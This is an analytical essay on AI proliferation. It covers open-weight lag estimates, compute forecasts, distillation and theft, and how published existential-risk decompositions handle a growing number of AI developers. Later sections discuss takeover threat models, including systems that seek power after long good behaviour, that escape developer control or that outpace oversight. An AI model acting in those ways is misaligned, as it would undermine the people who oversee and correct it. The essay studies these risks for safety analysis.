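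Open models are probably also further behind at hacking than their general scores suggest. AISI compared open and closed models on 70 short cybersecurity tasks and on longer simulated attacks. GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, matched closed models from four months earlier on the short tasks and from nearly seven months earlier on the long ones. AISI had found a gap of six to ten months for most of 2025. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also tested GLM-5.2 and judged it probably the best open-weight model for cyber work at its release, but well behind the strongest closed American models.

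By October 2026 Z.ai had a better model, GLM-5.3. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that it scored 160 on a cybersecurity version of the ECI, between GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162). This puts it six to seven months behind, although some of the scores rest on only a few tests. The leading closed models had reached 171 by then.

Most lag estimates look backwards. They find the older closed model that today's best open model resembles, so they cannot measure how long an open model will take to match today's best closed one. In April 2026, AISI saw unusually large jumps in cyber ability from two closed models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Mythos Preview. Half a year later, GLM-5.3 was still just short of GPT-5.5 and five points short of Mythos Preview. If an advance is harder to copy than earlier ones, a backward-looking estimate will not show this for months.

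| Source | Comparison | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | ECI, average since 2023 | 3.5 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | ECI, average for January to May 2026 | 4 months (6 by a stricter test) |
| Comparison of 17 benchmarks, 2026 | Public benchmarks | 4 to 6 months |
| The same comparison | Private benchmarks | 8 to 10 months |
| Mozilla, September 2026 | Length of tasks completed | 4.4 months |
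| AISI, mid-2026 | Cybersecurity tasks and simulated attacks | 4 to 7 months |
| Mantell and Stewart, October 2026 | Cybersecurity version of the ECI | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | Artificial Analysis index, best open model | 3 months (6 for the best American one) |

Whether the gap is growing or shrinking is less clear. The comparison of 17 benchmarks found that it was smallest around January 2025 and has grown since. *How far behind is open-source AI?*, which uses another Artificial Analysis index, found that it shrank from a peak of almost 10 months in December 2024 to between 2 and 3.5 months in 2026. The two trends start less than a month apart. DeepSeek released V3, a conventional model that was far behind, in late December 2024, and R1, a reasoning model that was much closer, on 20 January 2025. The gap shrinks if the trend starts from V3 and grows if it starts from R1,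 which is a good reason not to extrapolate either trend.

### Models that nobody outside has seen

These estimates all measure the lag from the date a closed model becomes available to outsiders, but the company that built it had it earlier. If the company keeps the model to itself for *H* months and the published lag is *L* months, the capability becomes available to download *L* + *H* months after it first existed. Epoch notes that leading companies do not always release their most capable models, for safety, commercial or competitive reasons, and Raschka gives a similar warning. Companies rarely publish *H*, so the true lag is longer than the measured one by an unknown amount.

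A longer true lag slows the growth in the number of actors, but it does not give everyone more time to prepare. AISI regards the lag as a window in which defenders can use the best closed models to fix weaknesses before the same abilities become available without safeguards. A hospital that first hears of a capability on launch day has only *L* months to prepare. The company also has the *H* months before launch, when it can study the model and choose whether to warn others.

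### What it takes to run a model

Downloading a model is almost free, but running a large one takes expensive hardware. Moonshot's Kimi K3, from July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters. Stored at one byte each, they take up 2.8 terabytes, and a computer needs to hold them in fast memory to answer at a useful speed. A high-end graphics card for home computers has about 32 gigabytes of memory, so the model would need almost ninety of them. Storing the parameters less precisely, at half a byte each, would halve that number at some risk to quality, but that is still far more cards than an ordinary home has.

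Organisations can rent the hardware. *What Open Technology Tells us about the Costs of AI* puts the price of running one full-precision copy of Kimi K2, a model with about a trillion parameters, on Google's cloud at about $29,000 a month. A medium-sized company or a university department could afford that, and one copy can serve many users. The group with $50,000 from the start of this section could run a model of that size for less than two months.

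People who don't need their own copy can pay a hosting company for each request, which is far cheaper. AISI estimated that one long attempt at a simulated cyberattack, using 100 million tokens (the small pieces of text that models read and write), cost about $85 with the closed Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. The last two figures are based on the developers' advertised prices, though AISI used other hosts for its tests. A hosting company can monitor its customers and cut them off, much as the provider of a closed model can, but with an open-weight model, a customer who loses access can switch to another host or rent a server and run the same model there.

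Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that, as of August 2025, models that fit on a consumer graphics card were matching the performance of frontier models within a year. That finding is more than a year old, and small models may well have more trouble with long or unfamiliar tasks than with benchmarks. If the finding still roughly holds, the individual who would have needed five years to afford training a model with Capability X could run a model close to it at home after one.

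The cost of using AI at a given level of capability is also falling faster than the cost of training a model to that level. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) tracks the lowest price of reaching a given score on five benchmarks. That price fell about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. In January 2025, scoring 75% on a set of PhD-level science questions cost about 30 cents a question with OpenAI's o3-mini. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents a question with another OpenAI model. The price falls fastest just after a model first reaches a score, at about 75-fold a year, and slows to less than fivefold a year two years later.

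This 13-fold figure may not apply directly to open weights, because it describes prices, which include profit margins and sometimes investor subsidies, and the science example compares two closed models. Much of the saving also comes from replacing an old model with a newer one that does the same work more cheaply. Someone who keeps running the file they downloaded last year benefits from better chips and software, but the file does not get smaller. A given capability becomes practical on a home computer only when somebody trains and releases a small model that has it.

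### Distillation and theft

Another developer can also copy some of a closed model's ability through distillation, which means training its own model on the closed model's answers. That developer pays for the queries and the training but avoids much of the research that produced the closed model. If it then releases the new model's weights, part of what the closed model could do becomes available to everyone.

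In September 2026 three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, among them DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an industrial scale. In talks that July, Chinese officials had reportedly defended distillation as a standard technique. Distillation is common and not in itself illegal, though OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use it to build competing models. In November Reuters cited an unnamed US official as saying that Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American ones. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

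If the American official is right, closed companies could lengthen the lag considerably by detecting and blocking customers who collect outputs in bulk. If distillation is only one factor among several, blocking it would lengthen the lag less, because the Chinese developers would still have their own engineers, data and methods. In either case, developers can't distil a model until they can query it, so a company can also delay its imitators by launching later.

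Theft does not have that limit, since a thief can take the weights of a model that the company has never launched. But a thief has good reasons to keep the weights private, in which case the theft adds one actor rather than thousands. Such a theft is also harder to correct, because the company may not know the copy exists. If the thief publishes the weights, the effect is the same as a release, except that nobody decided beforehand that the model was safe enough.

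### Could correction act on the few firms that release?

One objection to counting every holder of weights as a separate problem is that only a few companies release strong models. If correction acts on those companies before they publish, nobody has to chase the people who download the weights.

The objection is right that the strongest open releases come from few developers. Interconnects, a newsletter that follows open models, counts only four substantial sellers of closed models and far more developers of open ones. But of the 324 open models that *How far behind is open-source AI?* tracks, just 23 were better than every earlier open model when they came out. The paper links the recent narrowing of the gap with closed models to four Chinese developers: DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai and MiniMax. A government or an industry body that wanted to influence the next strong release would have few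 companies to talk to.

These companies can also delay releasing the weights. Moonshot sold access to Kimi K3.1 Pro for twelve days before publishing its weights. Abdullahi reported in *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* that Z.ai held back the weights of GLM-5.3 while it finished safety work, though by October Epoch was counting it as an open-weight model. During such a delay, the developer can do everything that the provider of a closed model can. One developer that finds a serious fault in that period can protect more people than thousands of users who find it later, so checking before release is probably the form of correction that takes the least effort for open models.

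To keep Capability X out of circulation for long, every company on the list would have to hold back its weights. On Raschka's figures, Amazon's Ergo is 84 days further behind the closed frontier than Kimi K3.1 Pro. If no Chinese company had ever released its weights and Ergo had still come out, open models would have been about three months less advanced. Three months could be valuable in an emergency, but it is not a long delay. Getting every company to hold back would be difficult because they work under different governments, and no single authority can make all of them wait.

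Some of them also have strong commercial reasons to release their weights. Moonshot stopped taking new subscribers three days after unveiling Kimi K3, because demand had used up its computing capacity. Krywko (2026), in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*, suggests that publishing the weights made business sense because other organisations could then run the model on their own machines and spread it much further than Moonshot could. A company short of chips loses more by withholding its weights than one that can serve all its customers itself.

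People also disagree about whether developers should hold back dangerous abilities. Clem Delangue, who runs the model-sharing company Hugging Face, argues that a defence that stops one attack can stop millions. In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, Papadatos of the nonprofit SaferAI calls this overstated, because a criminal group can change its tactics within a week and a hospital cannot. Papadatos thinks the industry should not release dangerous capabilities at all. The US government debated banning open weights in the summer of 2026 and decided against it, according to Mozilla.

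Even complete agreement among the releasing companies would cover only future models. Once one company publishes a model at a given capability level, the others cannot take that capability away from anyone by withholding their own models. Whoever downloaded Kimi K3.1 Pro in November 2026 can still run it in 2030, probably on cheaper hardware and with better tools. If researchers discover in 2028 that it behaves dangerously in some situation, Moonshot can repair its own service, but the other copies will keep the fault until the people who hold them or the companies that host them fix it.

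## How many actors can reach a given capability, and how fast does the number grow?

Nobody keeps a register of who has downloaded a model and could run it. Trained models are easier to count, because only a few organisations can do the largest training runs and most of them announce the result. Two research teams have used such counts to forecast how many models will exceed a given amount of training compute. Neither forecasts the number of actors, which is smaller than the number of models.

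### A forecast to 2028

Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, first estimated how fast the world's total AI compute is growing. The compute used to train notable models rose 6.3-fold a year from 2017 to 2023, while a separate analysis of chip supply and data centre construction projected growth of 3.4-fold a year. Kumar and Manning gave the lower figure three times the weight of the higher one, a choice they call subjective, to get 4.1-fold. They assumed that 40% of total compute goes into training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028, with the rest going to experiments and to running models for users.

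The next step is to divide the training compute among models of different sizes. In past years, each tenfold range of model size received roughly ten times as much total compute as the range below it. About 90% of each year's training compute therefore goes to models within a factor of ten of the largest one, and about 9% to models in the next factor of ten down. In 2023, for example, the largest model was Google's Gemini Ultra, at 5 × 10^25 FLOP, and all the models in the data used a total of 1.35 × 10^26 FLOP.

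The forecast also depends on the size of the largest training run. Kumar and Manning let it range from 5% to 50% of the year's training compute, and favour the lower part of that range because they expect more developers to join the leaders. At most two developers could train a model that large if it took 50% of the compute, and at most twenty if it took 5%. A program then fills each size band with randomly drawn models until the compute runs out. It repeats this 1,000 times, and the table shows the median result for the end of each year.

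| Models | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 | 90% interval for 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 10^25 FLOP, total so far | 45 | 77 | 117 | 165 | 103 to 306 |
| Above 10^26 FLOP, total so far | 7 | 24 | 47 | 81 | 45 to 148 |
| Above 10^27 FLOP, total so far | 0 | 2 | 10 | 27 | 9 to 56 |
| Within a factor of ten of the largest run, new that year | 14 | 15 | 16 | 15 | 7 to 35 |

The number of models above a fixed compute threshold grows by more each year. The total above 10^25 FLOP rises by 32 models in 2026, 40 in 2027 and 48 in 2028, though percentage growth slows from 71% in 2026 to 41% in 2028. Percentage growth is fastest just after the leaders pass a threshold. For example, the total above 10^27 FLOP rises from 2 to 27 in two years.

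The forecast number of new models near the frontier barely changes, mostly because of the assumptions. The forecast uses the same range for the largest run's share of compute and the same division of compute among run sizes every year, so extra compute makes all the runs bigger without putting more of them near the top. The historical record is better evidence, though it is limited. It contains seven models within a factor of ten of the largest run in 2020, 19 in 2021, 16 in 2022 and 11 in 2023, with no clear trend.

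Because algorithms also improve, the number of models at a fixed capability grows faster than the first three rows of the table suggest. If algorithmic efficiency triples each year, a training run of about 10^25 FLOP in 2028 would perform as well as one of 10^26 FLOP in 2026.

### How the forecast compares with later counts

The latest list with named models, from Epoch AI, runs to mid-2025 and contains 33 publicly disclosed models that were probably trained with at least 10^25 FLOP. Another 22 probably used less, but Epoch could not rule them out. Kumar and Manning's median estimates were 23 models for the end of 2024 and 45 for the end of 2025, which imply a mid-2025 figure close to Epoch's 33.

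This result is encouraging, but it tests only a few months of the forecast because they published in April 2025. They also checked their method against the counts for 2020 to 2023, and every count fell within the 90% interval. That check is weaker than it sounds, because they had fitted the method to data from the same years.

Only two models on Epoch AI's list have training compute estimates above 10^26 FLOP, xAI's Grok-3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, and Epoch labels the Claude Opus 4 estimate speculative. Epoch has to infer the training compute of many models from test scores. When it tried this on models whose compute it knew, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Several models on the list are only just above 10^25 FLOP, so an error of that size could easily put them on the wrong side of that threshold.

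The evidence for 2026 is less precise. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that tens of models were likely to pass 10^25 FLOP in the coming months. That is consistent with a median forecast of 32 new models for the year, but also with many other forecasts.

Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) gives a second forecast, using a somewhat different method that starts from investment in the largest training run rather than the world's total compute. Its median is about 10 models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2026, 30 a year later, 80 by the start of 2028 and more than 200 by 2030. Kumar and Manning's medians for the first three dates are 7, 24 and 47. The two forecasts agree fairly well at first and then diverge, though Epoch's 80 is still just inside Kumar and Manning's interval. Both rely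 on the same Epoch database, so a gap in the data would affect both.

One known gap is that the database includes only notable models, such as those that are widely used or cost more than $1 million to train. Most models near the frontier qualify, but many smaller ones do not. In May 2025, Epoch knew of at least 324 models that had probably used more than 10^23 FLOP, and only 156 of them were notable. Forecasts from this database therefore miss more and more models as the frontier moves further beyond a fixed compute threshold.

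### From models to actors

One company can train many models, so a count of models overstates the number of actors. The 33 models on Epoch AI's list come from 12 developers. OpenAI trained eight of them, Google six and Anthropic five. Inflection, Meta, Mistral, xAI and Zhipu (now Z.ai) have two each, and Aramco, ByteDance, Huawei and Nvidia have one each. The two models with estimates above 10^26 FLOP come from different developers.

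Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly collection of statistics, counts 95 notable models, large and small, for 2025, down from 98 in 2024. It attributes 19 of the 95 to OpenAI, 12 to Google and 11 to Alibaba. When a company releases another model, the count rises but the number of actors that correction must reach does not, although the new model may itself need correcting.

Epoch's list has 2.75 models per developer. If that ratio still held at the end of 2028, Kumar and Manning's median of 165 models would mean about 60 developers, with an interval of 37 to 111. The true number is probably below 60, because the totals include every model since 2023 and established companies keep adding to them. Nobody seems to have made a proper forecast of the number of developers, which Epoch AI names as a subject for future work.

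The 12 developers are those that trained a very large model from scratch and disclosed it publicly. Epoch counts DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 as one model because DeepSeek made R1 by training V3 further. The figures therefore leave out organisations that retrain somebody else's model, as well as governments and companies that train a large model in secret.

### An illustrative formula

Another approach is to start from budgets. Suppose the number of actors able to spend at least *K* dollars on a training run is proportional to

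*K*^(−*a*)

The exponent *a* describes how quickly the number grows as the price falls. If *a* = 1, a tenth of the price lets in ten times as many actors. If *a* = 0.5, it lets in about three times as many. Now suppose the cost of a fixed capability level falls by a factor *g* each year. After *t* years, the number of actors who can afford it is

*N*(*t*) = *N*(0) × *g*^(*at*)

As an illustration, suppose that five actors can reach the capability at the start and that cost falls 4.47-fold a year, as worked out earlier. The number of actors then multiplies by 2.1 each year if *a* = 0.5 and by 4.47 if *a* = 1. The table shows the number after three years, both for this case and for the slower case in which algorithms improve only 1.5-fold a year.

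| Yearly fall in cost | Actors after three years, *a* = 0.5 | Actors after three years, *a* = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 2.2-fold | 17 | 56 |
| 4.47-fold | 47 | about 450 |

The choice of *a* matters a great deal, and nobody has measured it for AI developers, but model counts give a rough hint. In mid-2025, at least 324 known models had probably used more than 10^23 FLOP, and 33 had used more than 10^25. Lowering the threshold by a factor of 100 therefore raised the count about tenfold, which corresponds to *a* = 0.5. That makes 47 more believable than 450, but the counts cover models rather than actors, and they reflect who trained a model rather than who could have paid to train one.

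The formula also assumes that budgets stay the same. If thousands of organisations spend more on AI, the number of capable actors will grow faster than the table shows.

### Why fewer actors would succeed

Paying for the compute doesn't guarantee the capability, because some developers get much better results than others from the same amount. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) relates models' scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, to their training compute, release date and developer. In the full sample, models from the Chinese company 01.AI outperformed those of small developers with similar compute and release dates. The gap was about what a 20-fold increase in compute would bring. Estimates for single developers are unstable, however. xAI's is positive in the full sample, negative among major developers, and strongly positive among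 major developers' larger models. The study is reasonable evidence that know-how can matter a great deal, but it doesn't show how many of the 47 actors would have enough of it.

A shortage of public text is a smaller obstacle for followers than for leaders. Projections in the *AI Index Report 2026* suggest that developers could run out of high-quality human text between 2026 and 2032, but an actor trying to match an older model needs no more text than that model was trained on. The specialised data that the leading companies buy from experts is harder to match.

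Some actors could struggle to get chips even when there are enough of them in the world. Five companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held about 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. TSMC in Taiwan makes nearly all leading AI chips. In a shortage, small buyers may have to wait, even in countries that US export controls do not affect.

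The total supply of chips is unlikely to stop small developers, though, because their combined demand is tiny compared with that of the leaders. A $100 million training run would cost $1.1 million after three years, so 450 such runs would cost about $500 million. Anthropic alone spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*. A chip shortage can still delay small developers considerably.

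### Rising costs at the frontier

At the frontier, however, training costs are rising 3.5-fold a year, and the compute used to train language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI figures updated in November 2026. If a leading run costs $100 million today and costs keep rising at that rate, a leading run in three years will cost about $4.3 billion. By then, matching today's run will cost $1.1 million, less than a three-thousandth as much.

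Staying at the frontier requires a budget that grows about 3.5-fold a year, which very few organisations can sustain. Epoch AI estimates that computing spending is growing fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI. China's six leading AI firms together earn about a tenth of the AI revenue of those two companies. Yet they have stayed within months of the frontier on many tests, so revenue is an imperfect guide to who can keep up.

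Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, bases a case for international control of AI on the cost of the largest training runs. Belfield argues that by 2030 these runs could cost hundreds of billions of dollars, more than almost any company in the world could afford, so governments could concentrate on the five to ten biggest companies. Belfield adds that the plan would be much less attractive if algorithms improved significantly or developers learned to spread large training runs across many sites.

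Better algorithms haven't undermined Belfield's argument at the frontier, because the leaders use them too. The argument is much weaker for capabilities the leaders reached two or three years earlier. A rule covering ten companies would miss most of the 47 actors in the illustration.

The number of developers that will remain at the frontier is uncertain. The world's AI computing capacity has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022, according to Stanford HAI, while the largest training runs have grown fivefold a year. If both trends continue, the largest run will take a growing share of the total and leave room for fewer rivals. Kumar and Manning, however, expected more developers to join. Epoch AI's median forecast is 11 models close in scale to the largest run in 2030. Its scenarios range from three, if only one or two developers can afford to continue, to 56, if investment booms and spreads widely.

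### Which count matters for correction?

Suppose that training a model capable of escaping its developer's control takes 10^27 FLOP at the end of 2026. Kumar and Manning's median forecast is that two models will have exceeded that amount of compute by then and 27 by the end of 2028, including three above 10^28 FLOP. Better algorithms would add other models that reached the same capability with less compute.

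If defences still can't handle models at the old capability level by 2028, correction has to cover everyone who trained a model that capable. If they can, correction can focus on the few companies still at the frontier.

Even then, the forecast has about 15 new models near the frontier to check each year, or 60 from 2025 to 2028.

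## Do published risk decompositions model a growing number of actors?

A risk decomposition could use forecasts like these as an input, so that someone who expects fifty capable actors would get a different probability of catastrophe from someone who expects five. Four published decompositions don't use the number of actors this way, although two of them come with long discussions of how many actors or separate AI systems there may be.

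The decompositions differ in whether they treat the number of actors as a variable, whether any step depends on time, whether correction must succeed once or repeatedly, and how they combine the risks from several actors.

### Later actors in Carlsmith's argument

Carlsmith's main concern about the growing number of actors is their variety. A larger group is more likely to include someone who is overconfident about a system's safety, who cares more about profit or power than about harm to others, or who faces no legal or market penalty for carelessness. Many actors may be careful, but some plausibly won't be. In a footnote he compares this to the winner's curse, the tendency of an auction's highest bidder to be the one who most overestimated the prize.

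He adds that different actors' systems may have similar safety properties. If it is easy to build systems that don't seek power, it will be easy for nearly everyone, and the number of actors will matter much less. But actors who spend less on safety can spend more on capability, so the least careful actors may have the strongest systems. He doesn't treat this as inevitable, since money and talent often go together with social responsibility.

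The number of actors matters even when each decision to deploy a system adds little risk, because small risks can accumulate "over time, and across many actors". Many uncoordinated systems could also together cause a catastrophe that none of them would have caused alone. In summing up his chapter on deployment, Carlsmith includes the growing number of actors in what he calls the key risk.

The framework in that chapter models one group of decision-makers who weigh the costs and benefits of deploying one system, and it treats the group as unified "for simplicity". The chapter then discusses the growing number of actors in words, as a complication.

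The chapter on correction also discusses later actors. Carlsmith expects weak systems to misbehave first, in ways that people can catch, but he gives several reasons why these "warning shots" may not be enough. People may recognise a problem without being able to solve it. More capable systems can better predict what people will notice, so the warnings may stop while the problem remains. Some actors may carry on anyway, because they think the risk is lower or are willing to accept more of it, which puts pressure on careful competitors to do the same. He compares this to climate change, which remains unsolved decades after scientists began to agree about it, partly because so many actors contribute to it.

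Correction could also make later actors safer. After a serious incident, companies might recall products and governments might pass laws, sign agreements or even ban some kinds of system worldwide. Carlsmith notes that accidents helped to reduce the use of nuclear power in countries such as the United States, and that nuclear weapons have spread less than he would have predicted in 1950. If AI failures had similar effects, actors that reached a dangerous capability later would work under stricter rules, and risk would grow more slowly than the number of actors.

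These feedback loops could fail, though. Capabilities may grow too fast for anyone to learn from each failure. A system may behave well for years after deployment and seek power only when its chances improve. And if safety makes systems more expensive or less capable, careful actors will be at a disadvantage, including those trying to use safe AI to stop unsafe AI.

Carlsmith concludes that an adequate response would probably have to change at least one underlying cause: the difficulty of making systems safe, the incentives to deploy them anyway, or "the multiplicity of actors in a position to take such risks". In his account, then, correction has to keep working as new failures occur, and limiting the number of actors is one way to achieve that.

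### How the number of actors enters the 5%

Carlsmith reduces all this discussion of deployment and correction to two credences, 65% for premise 4 and 40% for premise 5. In explaining the 65%, he says that there are many actors, that they vary widely in caution, and that he expects the less responsible ones to use dangerous systems first and put pressure on the rest. Against this, he lists warning shots, limits on what the systems can do, and everyone's strong reasons to avoid a trillion-dollar mistake.

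He explains the 40% in only a few sentences, none of which mentions the number of actors. He says that there is a very big difference between a trillion dollars of damage and the loss of all human power, especially if AI advances slowly, but that a world with that much damage is already in a dire position.

Carlsmith's decomposition accounts for time only through its 2070 deadline. He notes that a later deadline would raise his estimates, but he doesn't divide up the years before 2070. If dangerous systems first become possible in 2030, the number of actors has forty years to grow and correction has forty years in which to fail, compared with only five if they become possible in 2065. His credence for premise 5 has to average over all the possible dates, and he gives no separate figure for any of them.

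In an appendix, Carlsmith compresses the argument into three premises, partly to check whether the number of steps was distorting the result. The first premise stays at 65%. The second, about the difficulty of building safe systems, gets 35%, and the third, that deployed systems then cause an existential catastrophe by taking power, gets 20%. The product is again about 5%. Carlsmith doesn't treat this as a strong check, because he was already used to thinking in six premises. The three-premise version also makes it harder to ask about later actors, since a single probability covers everything from the first deployment to the loss of control.

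### Does "in aggregate" already cover everyone?

Carlsmith's premises can reasonably be read as including later actors. Premise 4 is about "some deployed" systems, and premise 5 is about their power-seeking "in aggregate", so they cover anyone who deploys a dangerous system before the deadline, whether a large company in 2030 or a university in 2060. Raising his 40% because there will be many actors could therefore count those actors twice.

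The defence correctly describes what the premises mean, but it doesn't show how he arrived at the numbers. Suppose two engineers each give a 30% probability that at least one dam in their country will fail by 2070. This covers every dam, including those not yet built. One engineer forecast how many dams there will be and how they will age, while the other thought about the dams that exist today. Because their answers are identical, only their working shows which of them allowed for new dams.

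Carlsmith's working shows that he allowed for the number of actors to some extent in premise 4, but the evidence for premise 5 is mixed. He had named the number of actors a few pages earlier as one of the causes that a lasting correction may have to address, so he probably still had it in mind. But his reasons for the 40% concern whether one badly damaged world recovers, which sounds more like a single crisis than a long series of them. Lifland complains that readers of premise 5 tend to picture a particular set of systems, and the people who assign the credences may do the same.

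The order of the premises supports the defence a little. Premise 5 assumes premise 4 is true, so it applies only to worlds where AI has already caused enormous damage. Such damage is more likely in worlds with many careless actors, so a forecaster who takes the assumption seriously will picture more actors, and less careful ones, than exist today. But Carlsmith warns that people find it hard to imagine how much they should change their minds once they assume the earlier premises are true.

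Readers can't infer from Carlsmith's 40% how many actors he expected, because his argument includes no forecast of their number. If he had learned in 2021 that developers would soon publish models only months behind the frontier, he might reasonably have raised the estimate, or left it alone because he had expected something similar. His May 2022 note doesn't settle this, because he raised the total without specifying how much of the increase came from premise 5.

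### Four ways to survive for thousands of years

Carlsmith lists what would have to go wrong. The philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2026), in *AI Survival Stories*, instead list what could go right. They start from a simple argument: AI systems will become extremely powerful, and if they do, they will destroy humanity. By "destroy" they mean extinction, a drastic and lasting fall in population, or a loss of people's ability to make meaningful choices. They describe four "survival stories", in each of which one of the two premises fails:

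- **Technical plateau:** scientific barriers prevent AI from becoming powerful enough to destroy humanity.
- **Cultural plateau:** humanity bans the research that would make it so powerful.
- **Alignment:** extremely powerful AI exists, but destroying humanity would not serve its goals.
- **Oversight:** some powerful AI would destroy humanity, but people reliably detect and disable it.

Humanity is destroyed only if all four stories fail. Cappelen and colleagues calculate the probability of this by estimating how likely each story is to fail if the earlier ones have failed, then multiplying the results. A 50% chance of success for each story gives a 6.25% risk of destruction (0.5⁴), a 10% chance gives about 66%, and a 90% chance gives 0.01%. They consider the 90% figures too optimistic and think the overall risk is at least 5%.

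Cappelen and colleagues use a time frame of "a few thousand years", so a ban that collapsed after fifty years would not count as a success. They therefore look for an equilibrium, an arrangement that can last because nobody has a strong enough reason to break it. They doubt that a ban would be one, because each developer can gain a great deal from more powerful AI while everyone shares the risk, and if one developer stops, its rivals continue. They give the Hindenburg disaster, which ended the development of airships, as an example of an accident that led people to give up a technology, but none of their examples has lasted anywhere near a thousand years.

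Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne made a similar point in reply to two commentators who suggested that unrest over lost jobs might lead to a ban on AI development. They replied that unrest in Europe might produce a European ban without changing policy in the United States or China. Countries that kept developing AI could then expect faster economic growth, which would tempt others to follow them.

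Alignment also has to last. Suppose a company builds AI systems that have no interest in people and immediately leave Earth to explore space. They would do no harm, but they would be useless to the company, which would then try to build systems that stayed. Cappelen and colleagues conclude that developers would have no reason to stop after one generation of harmlessly indifferent AI.

### How long must oversight last?

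Oversight is the survival story closest to correction, and Cappelen and colleagues' discussion of it comes close to describing a world with many actors. They argue that to survive for thousands of years, people would have to keep the risk extremely low across "a large number of somewhat independent events", involving different AI systems in different places under different kinds of oversight. Even small risks tend to accumulate unless they are perfectly correlated.

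They see three main obstacles. First, every safety measure depends on something that can fail, such as a human supervisor or an off switch. Second, safety has to be close to perfect because the period is so long and the systems keep getting stronger. Third, safety will not improve as fast as capability, even if AI helps with the research. There will be periods when nobody yet knows how to control a new ability, and over enough time one of these periods could be fatal.

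Success in making powerful AI systems safe could also create new danger, because developers will probably then try to make the systems more powerful, and the old safety measures may not work on the new ones. The new systems will still need oversight, even if oversight of the earlier ones worked.

In *Defending Alignment*, Svarc objects that nation-states also seek power and have conflicting goals, and that these facts alone are a poor reason to expect them to destroy humanity. Cappelen and colleagues reply that states deter one another because their power is roughly comparable, while people may have no way to deter a much more powerful AI. They add that over thousands of years, states do pose a serious risk of an extinction-level catastrophe. The time frame matters here, because one can accept this claim and still think states are fairly unlikely to destroy humanity this century.

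These arguments suggest that the probability of successful oversight should depend on both the length of the period and the number of separate systems. Cappelen and colleagues use illustrative figures between 5% and 90% for this probability, but don't derive any of them from a yearly risk or a number of systems. If the yearly risk were constant, a 50% chance of getting through 3,000 years would mean that all the world's AI together posed a risk of about 1 in 4,300 a year. But the same 50% could mean an even chance that somebody soon finds a permanent solution, after which the risk is zero. A later actor would threaten success that depends on a low yearly risk much more than success that comes from a permanent solution.

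More actors would probably reduce the chances of three of the four survival stories, a ban, alignment and oversight, because each has to cover everyone. A scientific barrier would stop everyone, however many try. Someone who gives each story a 50% chance gets a 6.25% chance that all four fail. If growth in the number of actors lowers the chance of successful oversight to 40%, that figure rises to 7.5%. If it also lowers the chances of a ban and of alignment to 40%, the figure is 0.5 × 0.6³, or 10.8%. With 30% for all three, it is about 17%.

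The method can handle this, because each estimate assumes that the earlier stories have failed, but the person making the estimates has to think of it. *What are the odds?* (Grossi, 2025), a commentary on the survival stories, argues that because of how the layers of protection relate to one another, someone with no reason to favour either outcome should assign destruction a higher probability than first appears. Having many actors adds another kind of dependence, because a single cause, such as a widely downloaded model, can weaken several layers at once.

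### Could more actors make the world safer?

Other survival stories may be missing from the list. Dung (2025), in *Estimating the probability of AI existential catastrophe*, argues that Cappelen and colleagues partly neglect worlds with many superhuman AI systems. In some of these worlds, systems with good goals might keep the dangerous ones under control, and humanity would survive even if people could not control them.

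Cappelen and colleagues are willing to add this as a fifth story, and they use a simple model to show why many systems could be safer than one. Suppose, for illustration, that any superhuman AI has a 60% chance of being aligned. If there is just one, humanity has a 60% chance of survival. If there are many, about 60% of them will be aligned, and if they all bargain rather than fight, humanity survives with roughly 60% of the world's resources. Most people would prefer that to a 40% chance of destruction.

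Cappelen and colleagues list several obvious weaknesses of the model. The systems may fight. A dangerous minority may be able to destroy humanity even if the majority tries to protect it. Aligned systems may be weaker than the others if making them safe reduces their capability. Cappelen and colleagues leave open whether one powerful AI or many would be safer.

The argument is fairly encouraging about actors who reach an old capability level late. If careful companies stay at the frontier and careless actors run models that are two years older, the aligned systems will usually be the stronger ones. The argument is much weaker if the least careful developers have the strongest systems, or if an old model can still do something that no newer model can stop. A risk model of actor growth should therefore allow an additional actor to reduce the risk as well as raise it.

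Dung contrasts the survival stories with the more traditional method, which starts from the assumptions needed for a catastrophe. Dung treats the result from survival stories as an upper bound, because the list of stories may be incomplete and so overestimate the danger. Cappelen and colleagues accept this in principle but doubt that the overestimate is large. The traditional method can underestimate the danger. Carlsmith describes his own result as a lower bound, because a catastrophe could happen even if some of his six premises were false.

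Using both methods is a sensible way to catch missing scenarios, but it does less to catch mistakes in the scenarios already listed. If people forget about new actors and so overestimate the chance that oversight will succeed, the supposed upper bound may be too low.

### One dominant AI in an economic model

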